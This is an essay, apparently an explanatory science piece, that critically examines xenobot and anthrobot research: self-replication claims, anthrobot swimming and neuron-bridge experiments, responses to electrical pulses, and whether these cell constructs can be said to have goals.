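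### Is it replication, and is it reproduction?

Brown announced "an entirely new form of biological reproduction". John Timmer, science editor of Ars Technica, thought even "replication" was too strong a word. According to Pioneer Works, he objected that xenobots do not make true copies of themselves, and that the team had only improved how moving clusters of cells gather other cells into smaller clusters.

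The C-shaped parents are his best evidence. If a parent passes on its shape, changing that shape should change the offspring's shape too. The team changed it, and the offspring were still spheres. This also casts doubt on whether the spherical offspring of spherical parents inherit their shape. Loose cells form the same ciliated ball when a researcher puts them together, so the resemblance comes from the kind of cell and has little to do with the parent's shape.

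The team's standard is less demanding. They call the offspring "functional self-copies" and write in the paper's summary of the result that the new clusters "look and move like" the old ones. By this standard, an offspring is a copy if it can swim and gather cells into further swimmers, as its parent does. Blackiston adds that biologists and roboticists have no agreed definitions for many of their central terms. He told Pioneer Works that biologists disagree fiercely about how to define an organism.

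The functional standard is reasonable, since children aren't duplicates of their parents either. By that standard, the swimmers that built more swimmers were copies. But this ability faded with each generation, and the last offspring in a run could not build any more swimmers. The offspring of C-shaped parents also lacked the C shape that had made their parents better at the task.

Another objection, from the University of Melbourne's *Will self-replicating 'xenobots' cure diseases, yield new bioweapons*, is that xenobots' offspring are "not made of or from" their parents, so xenobots replicate without truly reproducing. A parent xenobot only pushes together cells from other embryos, whereas a bud or an egg starts as part of the parent's body.

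Critics also object that the experimenter has to provide the cells. Bongard himself stressed the need for a ready supply when discussing the work on the radio programme Science Friday. The objection is weak if it means only that the material comes from outside. As the *Comprehensive Survey of Evolutionary Morphological Soft Robotic Systems* (2017) notes, every replicator needs material from somewhere, including animals, which have to eat.

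The loose cells that the experimenter provides are more of a problem. Von Neumann's machine builds something complicated from simpler parts by following its own blueprint. A loose frog cell already contains the complete frog genome, a supply of yolk and everything it needs to stick to its neighbours and grow cilia. The parent does not have to provide any of this, and Kriegman and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in a xenobot clearly corresponds to von Neumann's constructor, copier, controller or blueprint. Every generation of xenobots also depends on a supply of embryos produced by ordinary frog reproduction.

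"Kinematic replication" is therefore a fair name for the process if a copy only has to do what the original does. "Reproduction" suggests descent, for which the experiment provides little evidence.

Newer work on robots offers a closer match. *Robotic Budding* (2026) describes modular robots that collect loose modules and attach them to themselves until they double in size, then split into two robots with equal numbers of modules. The team demonstrated this with a three-module "trilobite" and a five-module "seal" that used the same hardware. Like xenobots, these robots depend on ready-made parts, but the process is meant to copy the particular body that carries it out. No later laboratory study appears to have taken xenobots beyond four generations. Technology Networks' 2026 account of neurobots mentions replication only as an earlier finding.

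### Could natural selection get started?

If xenobots can make more xenobots, they might in time acquire the selection history they now lack. For that to happen, they would have to differ in ways that affect how many offspring they have, and the offspring would have to inherit those differences.

Computer models met these conditions decades ago. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024) reviews evoloops, which are self-copying loops on a grid of squares that change state according to fixed rules. Each loop carries the information to make another. When loops interact, that information can change, and the altered loop produces altered copies. Evoloops were the first self-reproducers of von Neumann's kind to evolve by natural selection.

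Xenobots differ from one another, and some of the differences probably affect how well they build offspring. But natural selection also requires inheritance, which is missing here. The carved shape does not pass to the next generation. Neither do the parent's genes, because the offspring grow from cells that the experimenter took from other embryos. If a mutation made one xenobot exceptionally good at gathering cells, that xenobot would build more offspring than its neighbours, but the offspring would not have the mutation, and it would disappear when the parent died.

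This also complicates Levin and Resnik's suggestion that gathering cells is a new way for frog cells to reach the old goal of reproduction. Unlike a frog that reproduces, a xenobot that builds offspring passes on none of its genes.

Traits can be inherited without genes. Penrose's blocks passed on their arrangement, and prions, which are misfolded proteins, pass on their shape by making other proteins fold the same way. Kriegman and colleagues compare their xenobots with prions and with similar protein clumps that may have replicated before there were genes, though they do not offer xenobots as a model of how life began. Size is the trait a xenobot is most likely to pass on this way, if larger parents build larger piles.

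The existing trials are a poor test of this. Twelve parents shared each dish and pushed the same cells around, so a pile had no single parent, and nobody could compare the offspring of one xenobot with those of another. The team chose the largest offspring as parents for each new round, as a breeder would to increase size, but the offspring kept shrinking. This is some evidence against strong inheritance of size, but without a comparison group of randomly chosen parents, we can't tell whether the selection slowed the decline.

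A better experiment would sort spherical offspring by size into two groups, put each group in its own dish with the same density of loose cells, and measure the next two generations. If the descendants of the larger offspring stayed larger, xenobots would have a simple form of inheritance. Selection could still act over only a few generations, because the longest line so far ended after four.

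## Anthrobots and damaged neurons

Anthrobots do not reproduce, so they have even less chance than xenobots of acquiring a selection history. Gumuskaya and colleagues listed their inability to reproduce as a safety feature in a 2022 preprint. When the researchers laid clumps of anthrobots across a scratch in a layer of human neurons, neurons grew back underneath. This matters to the puzzle about goals because selection never favoured airway cells for mending nerve tissue, and nobody had engineered the clumps to make neurons grow.

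### From airway lining to free swimmer

In their 2023 study, Gumuskaya and colleagues chose adult human airway cells because these seemed unlikely to do anything new. Xenobots are made from amphibian embryo cells, and both amphibians and embryos have a reputation for flexible growth. The human cells, by contrast, had spent decades in the fixed lining of an airway.

The team bought the cells from a commercial supplier and grew them flat in a flask before seeding them into the protein-rich gel. They added retinoic acid, a relative of vitamin A that helps airway cells mature, and later dissolved the gel with an enzyme, which took about an hour.

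Removing the gel turns a cluster inside out. Airway lining has a ciliated side, which faces the air, and a layer of basal cells, which anchors it to the tissue below. In the gel, the basal cells cling to their surroundings, so they stay on the outside of the cluster. The team reasoned that without the gel the basal cells would move inwards and the ciliated cells would take their place. The cilia did appear on the outside, and a drug that blocks them sharply reduced the swimming, which confirmed that the cilia drive it.

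The experimenters influence the result even without carving or gene editing. A thicker medium produced smaller anthrobots that moved less, and the starting number of cells affected the anthrobots' size and how soon they moved. Other laboratories had already grown airway clusters with outward-facing cilia but had not studied how the clusters behaved.

About half of the clusters never swim. The team followed 2,281 of them for three weeks after removing the gel, and 1,127 began to move. The number moving rose most around day ten. Most of the clusters that didn't move also had cilia.

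The 2023 paper presents each anthrobot as the product of a single cell, but in a small sample from later work by the same group, most of those that grew had more than one founding cell. In *The Morphological, Behavioral, and Transcriptomic Life Cycle of Anthrobots*, Gumuskaya, Davey and colleagues (2025) photographed 28 developing anthrobots every two days while they were in the gel. Sixteen were single cells that never grew. Of the other 12, nine formed when separate clusters merged and three came from one cell alone.

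### Circles, lines and the layout of cilia

To classify the swimming, the team filmed 197 moving anthrobots for five hours each and cut their paths into half-minute stretches. They gave every stretch two scores. The first was straightness:

straightness = 1 − V

Here V is the circular variance of the headings, which is 0 if the anthrobot always points the same way and close to 1 if it points in every direction equally. The second score, gyration, measures how steadily the path turns, and it reaches 1 for a perfect circle.

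More than half of the 42,235 stretches counted as inactive, and the team set them aside. A clustering program sorted the remaining 18,524 into six groups. The team judged two pairs of groups to be nearly the same and merged them, leaving four types of movement:

| Type of movement | Share of active stretches | Chance that the next stretch is the same type |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 36% | 80.0% |
| Circular | 32% | 92.1% |
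| Curvilinear | 19% | 75.3% |
| Eclectic (irregular) | 13% | 39.6% |

Direct switches between circles and straight lines were very rare, at 0.3 per cent or less. Gumuskaya and colleagues conclude that each anthrobot has its own "distinct motility fingerprint", but the half-minute figures don't establish that. If every anthrobot switched at the average rate, it would circle for about six minutes at a time and swim straight for about two and a half, so it could change type many times in five hours. The share of its film that each anthrobot spent in its most common type would be a better measure.

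The team also mapped the shape and cilia of about 350 anthrobots and sorted them into three body types. The first is small, round and evenly covered in cilia. The second is large and irregular, with the most cilia. The third is intermediate in size, with its cilia concentrated on one side. About 85 per cent of the straight swimmers had the second body type, and 88 per cent of the circling ones had the third. None of the anthrobots known to travel had the small, round body type.

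That is a strong association, but the team knew the paths of only 28 of the mapped anthrobots, 15 circling and 13 straight, and had deliberately picked these from the two most different types of movement. Curvilinear and irregular swimmers would probably have been harder to tell apart by body type. The paper is also inconsistent about the anthrobots that never moved. According to the results section, 38 per cent of them had the second body type, but according to the methods section, none did.

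A mechanical explanation fits the pattern well. When cilia cover a round body, their pushes mostly cancel, so the body stays put or wiggles. Cilia bunched on one side push unevenly and turn the body. Gumuskaya and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the layout causes the movement. *AggreBots* describes building cilia-driven bots by joining modules of tissue. This method might let an experimenter rearrange the cilia and test whether the path changes as predicted.

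Jamie Davies, a developmental biologist at the University of Edinburgh, told Scientific American's *Robots Made from Human Cells Can Move on Their Own* that swimming is more or less inevitable once a cluster with beating cilia is free of the gel. The movement data give little reason to disagree, since they show regular motion and the experimenters did not push an anthrobot off course to see whether it returned. In 2025 the group still did not know what rules governed the motion and was beginning to test whether anthrobots follow gradients or learn. Positive results would be stronger evidence of goals than swimming in circles is.

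### Genes, age and a needle

The 2025 study followed anthrobots from the gel until they fell apart. The team filmed 27 of them turning inside out. While doing so, 12 moved around the dish and 15 stayed in place. One of the 12 wrapped itself around a stray filament, which ended up inside it. The paper suggests that anthrobots could collect debris this way, but this was a single case.

Anthrobots shrink as they age. All 36 in one experiment shrank at about the same percentage rate, so the larger ones lasted longer. This may be why the 2023 paper gives a lifespan of 45 to 60 days in one place and four to six weeks in another. Anthrobots that were still intact kept moving roughly as often as before.

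The team also measured RNA to find out which genes the cells were using. Of 22,518 genes, 8,992 differed significantly in activity between the original airway cells and the clusters that had just left the gel. Some of these genes help lay out an embryo. *BMP7*, which helps form the back-to-belly axis, became more active in the gel and less active over the next ten days. *SHH*, which helps distinguish left from right, was inactive at first and active by day ten.

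Many of these changes may come from the cells maturing or growing in three dimensions, rather than from becoming anthrobots or restarting an embryo's programme. The first comparison was between immature cells growing flat and clusters that still had their cilia on the inside and could not swim. Those clusters were ordinary airway organoids, which are lab-grown clusters that reproduce some of an organ's structure. Genes can also have more than one function. The team counts *FOXA1* and *FOXA2* as embryonic markers but also calls them key regulators of the lung's lining, the tissue these cells were becoming.

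According to the study, 13.4 per cent of the genes that became more active are also active in the morula, the solid ball of cells that a human embryo forms in its first few days. This figure means little without knowing the share of all human genes active in a morula, which could easily be higher.

The same goes for the claim that anthrobots shift towards "more ancient" gene expression. The original cells used 3,812 genes that humans share with all living things, and ten-day anthrobots used 4,004, a rise of 5 per cent. The study covered only the two oldest of 19 gene age classes. Anthrobots might use more genes of every age because one kind of cell has become several, and the number of ancient genes would then rise with the rest.

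The most striking claim is that turning into an anthrobot makes cells younger. The team used a methylation clock, which estimates age from chemical tags on DNA. In the paper's figure, cells from a 21-year-old donor have an estimated age of 23.7 years, ten-day anthrobots made from them 19.1 years, and 25-day anthrobots 20.0 years. The text instead gives 25 years for the donor cells and 18.7 for the ten-day anthrobots. The headline reduction of 25 per cent is based on the values in the text, while those in the figure give a reduction of 19 per cent.

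As a control, the team matured the same cells into flat airway tissue. The reading rose to 25.7, so maturing does not by itself lower it. But all the cells came from one young donor, and some readings rest on only three samples. The mix of cell types, which changes as a cluster develops, can also affect the reading. Gumuskaya and colleagues suggest that the cells weigh conflicting evidence about their own age, with signals from their new surroundings indicating that they belong to an embryo. The experiment doesn't test that idea, and a lower reading can be explained without it.

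The study's needle experiment is more relevant to goals because it disturbed the anthrobots. The team stabbed 23 of them with a hypodermic needle. Sixteen returned to their original rounded shape, six recovered partly and one did not recover. Nearly all the recovery happened within 20 minutes, and the team saw no further recovery over the next two or three days. Anthrobots that the needle cut in two stayed in two pieces.

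An elastic ball also springs back quickly and then stops. If the anthrobots were restoring a particular body, we might expect the six that recovered partially to continue repairing themselves, and perhaps the halves to rejoin. The paper attributes the repair to the general behaviour of epithelium, the sheet-like tissue that lines and covers organs, since selection never favoured self-repair in anthrobots. The experiment is therefore no stronger evidence than xenobot healing that a construct aims at its own shape.

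### Ten bridges across a scratch

For the neuron experiments in the 2023 study, Gumuskaya and colleagues grew a single layer of human neurons from stem cells and scraped away a long strip to leave a gap. They first released individual anthrobots into gaps 400 to 1,000 micrometres wide and filmed them. They kept 17 recordings after discarding those with poor tracking or in which the anthrobot never touched an edge. Anthrobots that moved faster or turned more overlapped more with the tissue at the edges.

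In a subset of 13 recordings, anthrobots with a moderate tendency to turn followed the edge most closely. The team had already removed anthrobots that often went backwards or in circles, so the subset over-represented those that travelled along the scratch. An anthrobot can also follow an edge without detecting it, because a body that always veers slightly to the left will keep running into whatever is on its left.

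The regrowth came from a separate experiment, in which the researchers put the anthrobots in place. Scientific American combined the two experiments when it described anthrobots "wandering" over the damaged layer and helping neurons to regrow. The researchers crowded anthrobots into a dish soon after removing the gel, while the basal cells were still exposed, and the anthrobots fused into larger clumps that the team called superbots. The researchers then laid each superbot across a scratch so that it touched both sides. They had in mind the bridges that ants make with their bodies, and wanted to see whether joining the two sides would start any repair.

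They made ten of these bridges. Five stayed attached to both sides for the full three days, and the neurons had closed the gap beneath all five. The team stained the neurons and measured how much of the image the stained cells covered at the bridge, elsewhere in the scratch and in the undamaged layer. Coverage under the bridges was significantly higher than in the rest of the scratch, both close to the bridge (p = 0.006) and further away (p = 0.005). It did not differ significantly from coverage in the undamaged layer (p = 0.37).

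Gumuskaya and colleagues describe this as full recovery. But with only five bridges, the test could easily have missed a real shortfall. Coverage also measures only where neurons are, not whether they formed working connections across the gap.

The rest of each scratch is a good control because it was in the same dish for the same three days and stayed mostly empty, so the gaps were clearly not closing on their own. The success rate is less certain. The team counted closures only among the bridges that had stayed attached, and neurons growing into a superbot might help hold it in place, so attachment could be partly a result of regrowth. The safest claim is that at least five of the ten bridges had a closed gap beneath them. Knowing what happened under the other five would be useful, because if the neurons closed those gaps too, lasting contact with both sides would be unnecessary.

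### What made the neurons grow

To test whether a solid object lying on the scratch would be enough to make neurons grow across it, the team laid pieces of agarose, a gel made from seaweed, on scratched layers for four days. No neurons grew across. Gizem Gumuskaya told Scientific American that the effect is "not merely mechanical", but that the team did not know the mechanism. Levin suspects that the anthrobots send signals, possibly chemical, to the neurons at the edges of the scratch.

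The agarose result rules out simple pressure but not physical bridging. Cells do not readily stick to plain agarose, whereas a superbot is soft, sticky and covered in proteins that a neuron might grow along. It might also carry traces of the gel it grew in, since the team makes superbots soon after dissolving that gel. Such gels contain proteins that help neurons grow.

A few more controls would help explain why neurons grow under a superbot. A superbot preserved with a chemical fixative would keep much of its surface, but its cells could no longer send signals. Liquid taken from a dish of anthrobots would contain any dissolved signal but provide no physical bridge. The team could also use the drug that stops cilia to test whether their beating helps by stirring the liquid. A living clump of some other human cell type would show whether the effect is specific to anthrobots or whether neurons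 will grow under almost any compatible tissue.

These results don't show whether superbots would help in a body. The dish had no immune cells, inflammation or scar. Gumuskaya and colleagues point out that it also lacked the chemical cues that normally guide repair, so the superbots may have had less help than they would get in real tissue. The published paper is more careful than the 2022 preprint in some places. Its abstract refers to "scratches" where the preprint's referred to "wounds", although its discussion still refers to healing. Astonishing Labs, a company Levin co-founded, paid for part of the work, which is another reason for an independent laboratory to repeat it.

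In 2026, Technology Networks still described the effect as occurring in neurons in a dish, and spinal cord repair as a future possibility. The neurobots of that year are made from frog cells, so they are not evidence of how anthrobots affect human neurons.

### An effect and a goal

Even if superbots turn out to release a chemical that makes neurons grow, they might not have the goal of repairing neurons. Willow bark contains a substance that relieves headaches, but nobody thinks the tree has the goal of relieving them.

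On the selected-effect theory, the regrowth is an accident, since no earlier superbot survived or multiplied because it helped neurons. The experiment doesn't show a goal on less strict theories either. Levin and Resnik's theory requires persistence and plasticity, and the experiment tested neither. The researchers put the superbots in the right place. After that, the neurons grew, and as far as anyone has shown, the superbots only had to stay where they were, though half of them did not stay attached to both sides.

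The researchers did have a purpose, which was to find out whether a bridge would start repair. In a paper with colleagues, Blackiston says he would keep the term "biological robot" for constructs whose movement someone uses, or designs, for a purpose specified in advance. If a surgeon used superbots to reconnect a nerve, the purpose would similarly be the surgeon's. But Blackiston's rule might not cover a superbot bridge, because the rule is about movement and the bridge works by staying still.

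An unpredicted effect can have an ordinary cause, but surprise can make a goal seem more likely than it is. Gumuskaya and colleagues write that no current model of cells or tissues could have predicted the anthrobots' effect on damaged neurons, which may be true. One possible cause, mentioned in their 2025 study, is that anthrobots release molecules that help their own healing and also affect nearby tissue. The neurons would then be benefiting from something that airway cells do for themselves.

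An experimenter could test for a goal by releasing mobile anthrobots onto a layer of neurons, with a scratch some distance away on one side and an equally large bare strip that had never held neurons on the other. Anthrobots that only swim and bump into things should end up in the two gaps equally often. If the anthrobots gathered at the scratch, left once it had closed and came back when the experimenter reopened it, the repair would be much harder to call a side effect.

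## First view: the constructs have no goals

The simplest answer to the puzzle is that the constructs have no goals. On this view, cilia or muscle move the body, sticky cells hold it together, and chemicals that the cells already make may affect nearby tissue. The cells have abilities of their own, but the body as a whole has no goal. *Wetware network-based AI*, a paper on chemical approaches to robotics, is less cautious and credits xenobots with "agency, persistence, and goal-orientation". A sceptic has to explain the behaviour behind such descriptions without mentioning goals.

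### Cells that sense, bodies that don't steer

Kriegman wrote in 2022, in an essay by Blackiston and colleagues, that xenobots have no known way of coordinating sensing with movement. He accepts that every cell in a xenobot can sense, act and communicate with its neighbours, but claims that the body as a whole does not use this information to guide its movement. To steer towards something, a xenobot would need a signal that reached its cilia and changed their beating according to where the thing was. Nobody had found such a link when he wrote, and the 2026 work on neurobots did not establish one. Kriegman adds that early tadpoles and balls of cut-out frog skin glide on their cilia in the same way and at the same speed, so ordinary skin has everything the swimming requires.

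His co-inventors vary in how far they agree. Blackiston asked a Pioneer Works reporter by email not to use words like "think", "goal" and "intelligence" about xenobots. Bongard writes in the essay that xenobots contain no formal instruction to find loose cells and push them together. That alone is weak evidence against a goal, since a simple thermostat contains no written instruction either. Levin is the most willing to talk of goals, but he wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet claimed any particular degree of agency for xenobots, and that work to measure it was under way.

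Biologists outside the group have been blunter. Davies told Scientific American that anthrobots' swimming is "just Newtonian mechanics" and an accidental function. Christoph Adami, a microbiologist at Michigan State University, suggested in Quanta Magazine's *Cells Form Into ‘Xenobots’ on Their Own* that xenobots may grow cilia as an automatic response to mechanical forces. He said the team had not shown that xenobots do anything abnormal for cells released from their usual constraints.

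Some sceptics object to a much broader claim, that all organisms, with or without nerves, have a capacity for goal-directed activity that neither bodily mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. DiFrisco and Gawne (2024), in *Biological agency*, consider this claim unsound and unsupported by current biology. *DiFrisco and Gawne response*, an essay on the science writer Philip Ball's website, replies that agency is a label for an emergent phenomenon, like melting. We can describe melting ice in terms of hydrogen bonds and still find it useful to call the change a phase transition. That is a fair defence of the label, but it doesn't help us decide whether xenobots deserve it. For that, we need a way to check for goals, as we can check whether ice has melted.

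*On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* cites other sceptics, including Figdor, Loy and Mallatt. One of their arguments is that "learning" in organisms without neurons may have little in common with what cognitive scientists call learning. But a system can correct for disturbances without learning, as a thermostat does, so a xenobot could fail every test of learning and still have a goal in that modest sense.

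### How a blind body builds a heap

Pile-making is harder to dismiss as evidence of a goal than swimming because it leaves the dish looking tidier. According to BBC Science Focus's *An AI created robots out of living tissue*, xenobots could push tiny glass beads as well as dye.

Suppose a swimmer with no senses crosses a floor covered in loose grains, pushing the grains in its path ahead of it. When it turns, or when the grains slip off to one side, it leaves them behind, and by chance some end up touching others. A clump is heavier than a single grain and drags more on the floor, so a swimmer that hits a clump is likely to slow down, slide round the edge and leave behind any grains it was pushing. Grains therefore join clumps more often than they leave them.

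A simple model makes the conditions clearer. For a flat, round heap of n grains,

growth rate = k√n (g − r)

Here g is the average number of grains that a collision adds to the heap, r is the average number it knocks off, and k depends on how many swimmers there are and how fast they move. The heap's width is proportional to √n, so swimmers run into a large heap more often than a small one. The heap grows as long as g is greater than r. As loose grains run out, g falls until it equals r, and the heap stops growing, although nothing in the swimmers represents its final size. If the grains are sticky frog cells, r is very small, and the heap may later become a swimmer itself.

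Physicists have seen similar effects in much smaller systems. *Dynamic clustering of passive colloids in dense suspensions of motile bacteria* (2021) reports that passive beads form clusters among swimming bacteria. Bacteria can sense chemicals, but the study's simulated swimmers could only push forward and collide. Clusters formed when these swimmers turned after hitting a bead, as a rod-shaped body tends to do. *Cooperation in a fluid swarm of fuel-free micro-swimmers* (2020) describes artificial swimmers that deposit passive particles and then move away. These systems show that gathering particles doesn't require senses, though it depends on the details of the collisions. The simulated xenobots of 2020 are closer evidence, since they made piles without sensing anything.

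*Active Particles in Complex and Crowded Environments* (2016), a review of self-propelled particles, reports that blind swimmers can also form clusters by trapping one another, whereas passive particles in a dilute liquid need strong attraction to cluster. The Niche's *Xenobots* (2021), a post on a stem-cell blog, likewise distinguishes xenobots coming together in a dish from xenobots working together.

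The neuron bridges can also be explained without a goal, since researchers put the superbots in place. The Niche's *Dishing on biobots like xenobots & anthrobots vs. organoids* asks whether anthrobots might help by secreting growth factors.

### What a goal would add

Blind swimmers would rebuild a heap after an experimenter scattered it, because scattering the grains raises g again. Rebuilding the heap therefore doesn't show that swimmers have a goal. A marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push, and few people would say it has the goal of getting there.

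In a thermostat, by contrast, the deviation changes what the system does, because a fall in temperature switches the heating on. If xenobots had the goal of making a heap of a certain size, they should stop at that size even with plenty of loose grains left. If someone removed part of the heap, they should bring grains to the gap. A swimmer heading for a particular place should turn back towards it after a push, whereas a blind swimmer would carry on from its new position and heading.

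### One electrical pulse in 155 recordings

The 2026 study by Le and colleagues has the most detailed data on how xenobots behave after a disturbance. The team used only existing data, keeping 155 recordings, each of a different xenobot, from 221 entries in an archive of electrical-stimulation experiments. A camera had photographed the dish every five seconds before and after a single 20-milliamp pulse, which lasted between 1 and 327 seconds. The team ignored movement during the pulse because the electrodes produced bubbles and the electric field acted on the dish. When the pulse began, 121 xenobots were moving and 34 were still.

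| Behaviour after the pulse | Xenobots that did it | Estimated probability after 5, 60 and 240 seconds of current | Did pulse length matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped within ten minutes | 61 of 121 | 2%, 35%, 76% | Yes |
| Moved faster than before | 21 of 121 | 48%, 18%, 9% | Yes |
| Slowed but kept moving | 37 of 121 | 64%, 33%, 20% | Weakly |
| Stopped, then moved again | 36 of 81 | 83%, 56%, 38% | Unclear |
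| Started moving from rest | 10 of 34 | 62%, 36%, 24% | No clear effect |
| Reversed its turning direction | 10 of 59 | 16%, 17%, 17% | No |

The effect on stopping is strong. None of the 22 moving xenobots that received a pulse of 30 seconds or less stopped within ten minutes, compared with 17 of the 19 that received more than 220 seconds. The result for starting from rest is much less certain. The estimated probability of starting falls steeply with pulse length, but the estimates come from only 34 xenobots, which may be too few to detect a real effect.

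It is also unclear whether short pulses speed xenobots up. Ten of the 22 in the short-pulse group were faster afterwards, but the team counted any increase in average speed, and about half would be faster if the pulse did nothing and speeds varied at random. The archive has no recordings of xenobots that received no pulse. Le and colleagues tried to make up for this by marking fake pulses in the footage from before the real ones. Their test flagged 21 to 23 per cent of the fakes as significant in each direction, instead of the intended 5 per cent, because xenobots change their behaviour over tens of minutes without any stimulation. The team therefore makes no claim about what a pulse does compared with no pulse.

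The team also trained a model to turn written instructions into pulse lengths. The model produced a short pulse for instructions such as "never let it come to rest", and its output was at the correct end of the range for all 26 instructions that were not in its training data. The team has not yet tested these pulse lengths on new xenobots. In any case, the aim in such an instruction belongs to the experimenter.

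These results fit the view that a xenobot is a bundle of motors. A long pulse may disable the cilia, while a shorter one leaves their layout, and therefore the direction of turning, unchanged. But the results don't rule out a goal, because a strong enough shock would stop an animal too. To reveal a goal, an intervention would have to change what a xenobot works towards, as turning up a thermostat changes the temperature it maintains even when a window is open. Nobody has shown that a xenobot maintains its new speed against disturbances after a pulse. Levin and Resnik would accept a goal if it helped us predict and control xenobots, but here we can do that using pulse length, without assuming a goal.

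Recovering cilia would be enough to make the 36 xenobots that stopped move again, so their restart doesn't show persistence. The team also looked for new types of movement after the pulse. Compared with earlier footage, 0.7 per cent of the three-minute stretches were unusual, which is less than the 1 per cent expected by chance. There was no sign that the xenobots found a new way of coping, although the search used only seven measures of speed and path.

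### Closed wounds and circled particles

Levin's main reply is that living tissue returns to its shape when disturbed. He told Quanta Magazine about a xenobot that researchers had cut almost in two, so that it opened like a hinge. It closed again, which requires considerable force at the joint. The Niche described the cells as "just aggregating back together".

Levin is right that if cells pull the halves together, a model of passive sticky particles leaves out that force. But skin cells tend to reduce their exposed surface after damage, and closing a hinge does that. The body could become round again because cells along the cut pull on their neighbours, without anything in the tissue specifying a round body. The behaviour of the carved notches also fits such a local process.

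Levin has better evidence of correction in tadpoles. His group rearranged the organs of their faces, but the organs took unusual paths to the right places and the tadpoles became frogs with normal faces. A system with a goal should reach the same end from different starting points in this way. But frogs have a long history of selection for frog faces. The experiment suggests that frog cells can correct towards a shape in their usual body, but it doesn't show whether they do so in a xenobot.

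Xenobots also respond to their surroundings. Levin says they circle particles and turn corners in mazes without bumping into anything, and his group has reported that they respond to sound. When researchers pinch one xenobot in a row of three, a pulse of calcium appears in the other two within seconds.

The circling is the easiest to explain. Constant veering to one side could produce it, and Kriegman and colleagues predicted in simulation that pairs of walkers would orbit each other before they saw it in the dish. Turning corners without touching the walls is more impressive, but cilia push water against a nearby wall, which might turn the body before it makes contact. The calcium pulse suggests that a signal passes between xenobots, which is compatible with Kriegman's view. It would count against his view if the other two then swam away from the pinched one, whichever side it was on.

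### Two heaps and a missing half

*Behaviorist approaches to investigating memory and learning*, a primer for bioengineers, treats how much xenobots sense, decide and learn as an open question. For pile-making, an experiment could test a case where the blind account and the goal account predict different results.

The experimenter would let swimmers gather grains until a dish had two heaps of equal size, then remove half the grains from one heap and scatter them midway between the two. If the swimmers are blind, the intact heap should receive slightly more of these grains because it is wider, between 50 and 59 per cent on the simple model above. If the swimmers have the goal of keeping heaps at a certain size, most of the grains should go to the damaged heap.

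Removing grains might leave a ragged edge that traps new ones, so the experiment needs a control, such as dishes with magnet-driven plastic beads instead of swimmers. If the damaged heap also gained more grains than the other heap in those dishes, its edge would be the likely cause. If it gained more only with living swimmers, whichever heap the experimenter damaged, the result would be strong evidence against Kriegman's model of the swimmers as blind motors.

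An even split would be evidence only against the claim that xenobots have the goal of keeping heaps at a certain size. A defender could answer that they have some other goal, and almost any behaviour would fit a goal chosen after seeing the result. The goal therefore has to be named before the experiment starts, so that a failed prediction would count against the view that xenobots have goals. Levin has already invited readers to register predictions about what cells like these will do, and supporters of xenobot goals could do the same.

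## Second view: old cell abilities in a new setting

The sceptic's account of how a xenobot swims leaves open where its cilia and sticky cells came from. Most evolutionary and developmental biologists would look first to the history of the cells for an answer. On this view, xenobots and anthrobots do what skin and airway cells have always done, but in a new setting.

### What the cells do in a tadpole or an airway

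Each ciliated cell in a tadpole's skin has about 150 cilia, according to *PCD Genes*, a review of research on cilia and the diseases that faulty cilia cause. The cilia keep liquid moving inside the egg and, after hatching, move water along the skin. *Mucociliary Wnt signaling promotes cilia biogenesis and beating*, a study of a closely related frog, reports that the flow runs from head to tail, removes pathogens and helps the embryo get oxygen. Similar cells in the human airway sweep away mucus and the dirt trapped in it.

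Cilia move a tadpole forwards by pushing water backwards. Frog embryos lying on a gel slowly glide ahead, and the Wnt researchers used the average gliding speed of anaesthetised embryos to measure how well the cilia worked. In *The evolutionary conserved FOXJ1 target gene Fam183b is essential for motile cilia*, researchers blocked a related gene on one side of *Xenopus laevis* tadpoles. The tadpoles glided on their untreated side but not on the treated side, where the cilia were fewer and shorter. The paper gives no figures for the gliding, but its films of the cilia show a clear loss of movement.

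Cilia were moving whole frog bodies before anyone made a xenobot, though along a surface rather than through open water. In his 2022 essay with colleagues, Blackiston agrees that biologists had reported this kind of movement for decades, and says he wouldn't claim to have discovered anything unexpected in it.

The ball also has a counterpart in the embryo. Cells that will grow cilia start beneath the embryo's surface and push into the outer layer. *Tissue mechanics drives regeneration of a mucociliated epidermis* describes clumps of frog embryo cells that grew a new skin like the embryo's, with ciliated and mucus-secreting cells, within a day of coming together. Quanta Magazine attributes the rounding into a ball to the response that helps a frog's wounds close.

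This history makes it less surprising that frog and human constructs both swim. Gumuskaya and colleagues showed with anthrobots that swimming does not require amphibian or embryonic cells. But *PCD Genes* notes that tadpole skin and the lining of mammalian airways contain very similar cell types, though they develop from different embryonic layers. The researchers started with a ciliated lining both times. A construct made from tissue with neither cilia nor muscle would be a harder test, because this view gives no reason to expect it to swim.

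### The argument, and whether selection shaped the parts

The view rests on a short argument:

1. Natural selection shaped the abilities of the cells.
2. Those abilities, together with the construct's new shape and surroundings, produce its behaviour.
3. So the behaviour needs no further explanation.

Newman (2023) rejects the first premise in *Inherency and Agency in the Origin and Evolution of Biological Functions*. He argues that most essential functions in animals were already present in the cells from which animals evolved, and are "not selected effects". Big Biology's *Inherency in evolution (with Stuart Newman)* (2023) summarises his alternative, in which the inherent traits of groups of cells determine which forms they can take, and selection modifies those forms later. His examples include sponges and placozoans, which closely resemble the earliest animals. Placozoans are tiny and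 flat, have no nerves and glide on cilia, so they look a little like xenobots.

If Newman is right, cells may have stuck together and formed balls before selection favoured them for doing so. But selection can preserve an ability it did not create. *PCD Genes* reports that faulty cilia can leave frog embryos with excess fluid in the brain or with organs on the wrong side. Such embryos are less likely to leave offspring, so selection tends to remove the mutations responsible. The cilia involved are inside the body, but they share many genes with the cilia on the skin.

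Selection may also have shaped how ciliated cells are arranged. In frog skin and the human airway, these cells are spread thinly among other cells. Boselli, Jullien and colleagues (2021), in *Fluid Mechanics of Mosaic Ciliated Tissues*, calculated that neighbouring bundles of cilia interfere with one another, so cilia drive water across the tissue best when they cover only a small part of it. This could explain why selection favoured a sparse layout, but the study did not compare the survival of frogs with different layouts. The first premise is therefore safest as a claim about what has maintained the cells' abilities, while Newman's argument is mainly about how those abilities began.

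### Feathers and water fleas

Biologists have two established concepts that describe old abilities appearing in a new setting. One is exaptation, the reuse of a trait in a new role. Feathers are the usual example. Dinosaurs that could not fly had them, probably for warmth or display, and some of their descendants later used them to fly.

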